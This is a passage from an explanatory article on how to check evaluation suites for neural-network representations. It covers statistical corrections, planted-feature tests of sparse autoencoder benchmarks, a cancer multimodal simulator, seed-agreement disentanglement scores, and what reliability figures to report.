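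The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. But the smallest p-value possible with B random networks is 1/(B + 1). With 100 networks this is 0.0099, so no task could pass. A task could pass only with at least 3,999 networks.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of findings that are false. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05/200, and accepts every task up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the trained network beats all 100 random networks on 60 tasks, each of those tasks has a p-value of 0.0099. The 60th threshold is 0.015, so all 60 count as findings. If it beats them all on only 30 tasks and the other p-values are much larger, none of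 the 30 counts, because the 30th threshold is 0.0075. This holds even if the trained network is far ahead on all 30.

Another approach needs no extra networks. The experimenter puts the scores on a common scale, such as standard deviations above the random networks' average for each task, and records each random network's highest score across the 200 tasks. A task counts as a finding if the trained network's score on it exceeds at least 96 of the 100 recorded maxima. This method also allows for overlap between the tasks, which would make Bonferroni's correction stricter than necessary.

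### Planted features

A suite that never reported anything would pass every negative control. Positive controls show whether it can detect information that is really there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a positive control for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features. Instead of taking activations from a language model, a program generates them from 16,384 planted features. Each feature is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For every artificial activation, the program decides which features are active (34 on average), gives each a strength, and adds everything up:

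x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is inactive) and b is a constant. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly. To imitate real concepts, about two thirds of the features form trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal", and two features with the same parent are never active together. Other features tend to occur together.

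The experimenter knows which features are present in each activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could measure how well each autoencoder's features detected the planted ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to detect those features, and most of the shortfall came from the autoencoders.

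They also compared feature recovery with reconstruction, meaning how closely an autoencoder reproduces the activations. Reconstruction is convenient because measuring it doesn't require knowing the true features. But the kind of autoencoder with the best reconstruction, matching pursuit, was poor at finding the planted features, so reconstruction would have been a bad basis for choosing an autoencoder. When the directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match to the features got worse.

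### Auditing a suite in use

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used these planted features to check SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. He trained 35 autoencoders of varying quality and added a perfect one, built directly from the planted features. He then recreated three of the suite's tests:

- **Sparse probing** trains a probe to detect a property from only a few of the autoencoder's features.
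- **Targeted probe perturbation** erases the features that matter most for recognising one class, and checks that probes for similar classes still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a probe on data where two properties always occur together, then erases the features linked to the unwanted one and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Each autoencoder could represent up to 4,096 features. Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common planted features, and used tasks about the rarer ones as negative controls. A test's scores should correlate with the autoencoders' true quality on the common features but not on the rare ones. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the true quality, measured by how closely the learned directions match the planted ones.

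| Test | Features read or erased | Common features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Only sparse probing behaved roughly as it should. With 500 features erased, spurious correlation removal gave better autoencoders lower scores. With 10 erased, the correlation between its scores and autoencoder quality looks reasonable, but it still ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation across trained autoencoders alone would not have revealed this, so including a perfect case is useful whenever one can be built.

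Sparse probing has a different weakness, which is that it can hardly detect further improvement once an autoencoder is fairly good. With 16 features, its accuracy was above 99% for almost every trained autoencoder, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 out of 1.

### A simulator with four possible answers

A positive control can also test a procedure for choosing between rival explanations. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) develops such a procedure for cancer research, where some networks learn from a microscope image and a record of gene activity taken from the same tumour. It considers four explanations for why a label seems predictable from the image: biology that both measurements reflect, biology that only the image reflects, a batch effect such as a difference between hospitals, or no real signal.

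Their simulator creates hidden variables for shared biology, for biology specific to each measurement, and for batch effects. It mixes them into two sets of artificial measurements and makes the label depend on whichever hidden variable the experimenter chooses. The decision procedure receives the frozen representations and the labels of several groups of artificial patients, but not the hidden variables.

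The procedure first checks whether the two representations have anything in common, and uses shuffled labels to test whether there is any signal. If a network keeps shared and specific information in separate parts of its representation, the procedure checks which part predicts the label. It also tests whether the signal is stable across groups of patients with different batch effects. If the evidence is unclear, it returns "indeterminate".

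The table shows how often it gave the right answer with 1,000 patients per group, when the chosen variable explained at least half of the variation in the label. CCA and CLIP produce a single representation for each measurement, while JIVE and DisentangledSSL separate shared from specific information. Some ranges cover two kinds of network.

| True source of the signal | CCA | CLIP | JIVE | DisentangledSSL |
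|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared biology | 95–98% | 95–98% | 88–96% | 37–86% |
| Batch effect | 23–45% | 58–83% | 23–45% | 58–83% |
| Biology only in the image | 0% | 0% | 92–96% | 22–94% |
| No signal | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

The bottom row is a negative control, and the procedure passed it with every kind of network. The most worrying error is reporting shared biology when the signal comes from something else. With CCA, the rate of this error rose from 1% for weak signals to 24% for the strongest, and from almost zero with 50 patients to 22% with 1,000. More data helped the procedure detect a signal, but CCA has no separate parts in which to locate it. With JIVE and DisentangledSSL, the rate stayed close to zero because the procedure usually answered "indeterminate" when confidence was not justified.

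Some batch effects were much harder to detect. The procedure identified only 4% to 5% of cases in which the patient groups differed in a way unrelated to the batch effect behind the label. A single detection rate for all batch effects would not have shown this difference.

### Scores based on agreement between seeds

The same approach can test a score that requires no factor labels. Experimenters first calculate the score on data with known factors, where they can check it, and then use it on data whose factors are unknown.

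Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, did this with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). The method is for variational autoencoders (VAEs), which add noise to their representation during training and limit how much information it carries. It assumes that successful networks all learn similar representations, while unsuccessful ones each mix the factors in their own way. It has four steps:

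1. Train many networks, using several random seeds for each choice of settings.
2. Pair each network with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. Score how well the individual numbers in the two representations match.
4. Take the median over a network's pairs as its final score.

For the third step, the experimenter makes a table of the similarities between every number in one representation and every number in the other, ignoring signs and leaving out numbers that carry almost no information. Ideally, each row and each column contains one high value and otherwise zeros. The score for the pair is the average, over all rows and columns, of

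(highest value)² / (sum of the values)

In the earlier example of the dot, suppose two networks learn position and brightness (z₁ and z₂), but in a different order. Each row and column then contains one 1 and one 0, so the score is 1. If one network learns z₁ and z₂ and the other learns the mixtures u₁ and u₂, every correlation is about 0.71. Each row and column gives 0.5/1.41, so the score is about 0.35.

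Duan and colleagues calibrated UDR on dSprites and 3D Shapes, using networks that Locatello and colleagues had already trained. The networks were six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and 50 seeds per setting. UDR's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that use the true factors. This rose to 0.60 when the pairs could include networks with different settings. The average correlation among the four factor-based scores was only slightly higher, at 0.67.

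Individual results vary a lot around these averages. For one kind of VAE, UDR's correlation with one factor-based score was 0.40 on dSprites and 0.81 on 3D Shapes. Good calibration on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, even when both consist of simple computer-drawn shapes.

UDR also has predictable errors. It gives a good network a low score if all the networks it is compared with are bad. A network that finds only some of the factors may score higher than one that finds them all, because VAEs often separate a few factors more cleanly than many.

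Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compared networks by how their activations change during training rather than by their finished representations. With 25 seeds per choice of settings, their method's correlations with three factor-based scores on dSprites were between 0.60 and 0.69. These correlations are for the average quality of each choice of settings, so they do not show that the method can identify the best individual network.

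### When all the seeds share a bias

Networks can also agree because they share a bias. If the networks trained from every seed learn the mixtures u₁ and u₂, the UDR score is 1, just as it would be if they had all learned z₁ and z₂.

VAEs do have such a bias. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) traces it to a common simplification, in which the noise added to each number in the representation is independent of the noise in the others. This makes the numbers line up with particular directions, roughly those along which the images vary most. In the paper's experiments, VAEs trained without the simplification no longer favored any direction.

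In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue that VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because the directions of greatest variation in the data happen to match the factors. To test this, they changed every image in dSprites and 3D Shapes slightly, which shifted those directions but left the factors the same. The leading VAEs failed to separate the factors in the changed images. A different kind of method, which uses the order of images in a sequence, did as well as before.

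This weakens the calibration of UDR, because the datasets used to check it share the property that makes VAEs work. On the altered images, models trained from different seeds might agree on the new directions and score well despite mixing the factors. Duan and colleagues base UDR on the same theory about VAEs, and they limit their assumption to datasets that aren't designed to defeat it. They also accept any of several equally good sets of factors, so agreement on an unexpected set isn't necessarily an error. But nobody knows in advance whether a new collection of photographs resembles the original dSprites or the altered version, so it would make sense to calibrate such scores on both.

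### The light tunnel as a physical control

Most methods for recovering hidden factors have been tested only on artificial data that meet their assumptions. Gamella and colleagues built their light tunnel to test such methods on real measurements. Comparing each method's results on real and simulated images helps locate the cause of a failure.

The method that did far worse on real images than on simulated ones assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. But the real light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method fails because of the noise.

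A second method, multiview learning, looks for information shared by two kinds of measurement. In one test, its inputs were the images and readings from a sensor on one polariser. The readings were almost identical to the polariser's true angle, so the method only needed to find that angle in the images. It recovered the colours of the light from another pair of measurements but failed to recover the polariser angles, although a network with the same architecture can learn them when trained on the true angles.

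The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the experimenter changes one setting at a time. The average R² between its learned variables and the settings they were supposed to represent was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. The highest R² between a variable and a setting it was not supposed to represent was above 0.6 in both cases. Because multiview learning and CITRIS had the same problems on simulated images, the noise in the real images can't be the main reason for their failure. Training difficulties or too little data could explain it.

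In some of these tests, the true factors depended on each other. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) warns that both R² and the usual correlation score can be misleading in that case. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9, for example, a representation that contains only the first can predict the second with an R² of 0.81.

Methods have had more success with a different problem in the tunnel, working out which measured variables affect which others. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results there from a network trained only on artificial data, but that network received the variables as numbers and did not have to find them in images. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 24 realistic computer-generated scenes with known causal variables and found that complex images remain difficult even in simulation.

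Gamella and colleagues point out that a method that can't handle a system as simple as the tunnel will probably fail on more complicated ones, but success in the tunnel doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

### What carries over to a real network

Results from negative controls are easier to apply to a real network than those from positive controls. A randomised copy of the network under study has the same architecture and processes the same data, so its results require little extrapolation. Positive controls rely on planted features, which are informative only if the real network stores information in a similar way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

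Steiner and colleagues applied their procedure to data from 8,979 cancer patients, using some labels whose source they knew. It correctly reported "no signal" in 94% to 96% of cases, about the same as in the simulator. But it misclassified batch effects and similar confounders as shared biology in 94% of cases with CCA and 92% with CLIP, compared with 25% and 20% in the simulator. To find biology specific to one measurement, DisentangledSSL needed a weak separation setting in the simulator but a strong one on real data.

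Calibration can also vary between artificial datasets. When Chanin changed how the planted features were generated, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Repeating a positive control under several plausible assumptions shows whether the result depends on one of them.

An experimenter can also plant information in a real network by adding a random direction to the activations of half of the inputs, then check whether the suite detects the difference. Repeating this with weaker and weaker signals gives a detection limit for that layer and dataset. The limit applies only to information stored in the same simple form.

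### Four measurements to publish with a suite

The first is the false-positive rate, the share of negative controls on which the suite produces a finding. This rate is best computed per network rather than per task, because a single random network may by chance produce false findings on many related tasks. Even if a suite produces no findings on 100 random networks, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

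Sensitivity, the share of planted information that the suite detects, needs a margin of error too. If the suite finds 17 of 20 planted features, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. Sensitivity depends on the strength of the signal, so a curve of sensitivity against signal strength is more useful than a single figure.

Readers need both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate to judge a finding. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks and the network has learned something relevant to 100 of them. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% per task, the suite produces 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so only 64% of its findings are correct. If the network had learned something relevant to half of the tasks, 94% of the findings would be correct.

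A test is stable if its scores vary little when it is repeated on the same network and when the network is retrained. Chanin measured the first kind of variation by running each test in SAEBench five times on the same autoencoder. For a difference between two autoencoders tested once each to be statistically significant, it must be about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores. The required difference in accuracy was 0.004 for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and 0.035 for a version with five. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, the required difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

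To measure the effect of retraining, Chanin trained four similar autoencoder designs with three seeds each. On several tests, the best design was different for each seed. The designs differed by clearly more than random variation on only 7 of the 34 measures he examined, and four of those measured reconstruction. If he had trained each design only once, the highest score would often have been due to the seed.

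The last measurement is how well the suite predicts performance on new tasks. These tasks should come from a different procedure, because a suite can easily predict performance on tasks that share its biases. Patel and Balestriero, for example, drew both their formulas and their probe labels from the same table of similarities. Duan and colleagues compared their ranking of networks with results on two outside tasks. The ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of predictions made from the representations, compared with an average of 0.72 for scores that use the true factors. Its correlation with how quickly a simulated agent learned was 0.56, and the agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the highest-ranked network than with the lowest-ranked one.
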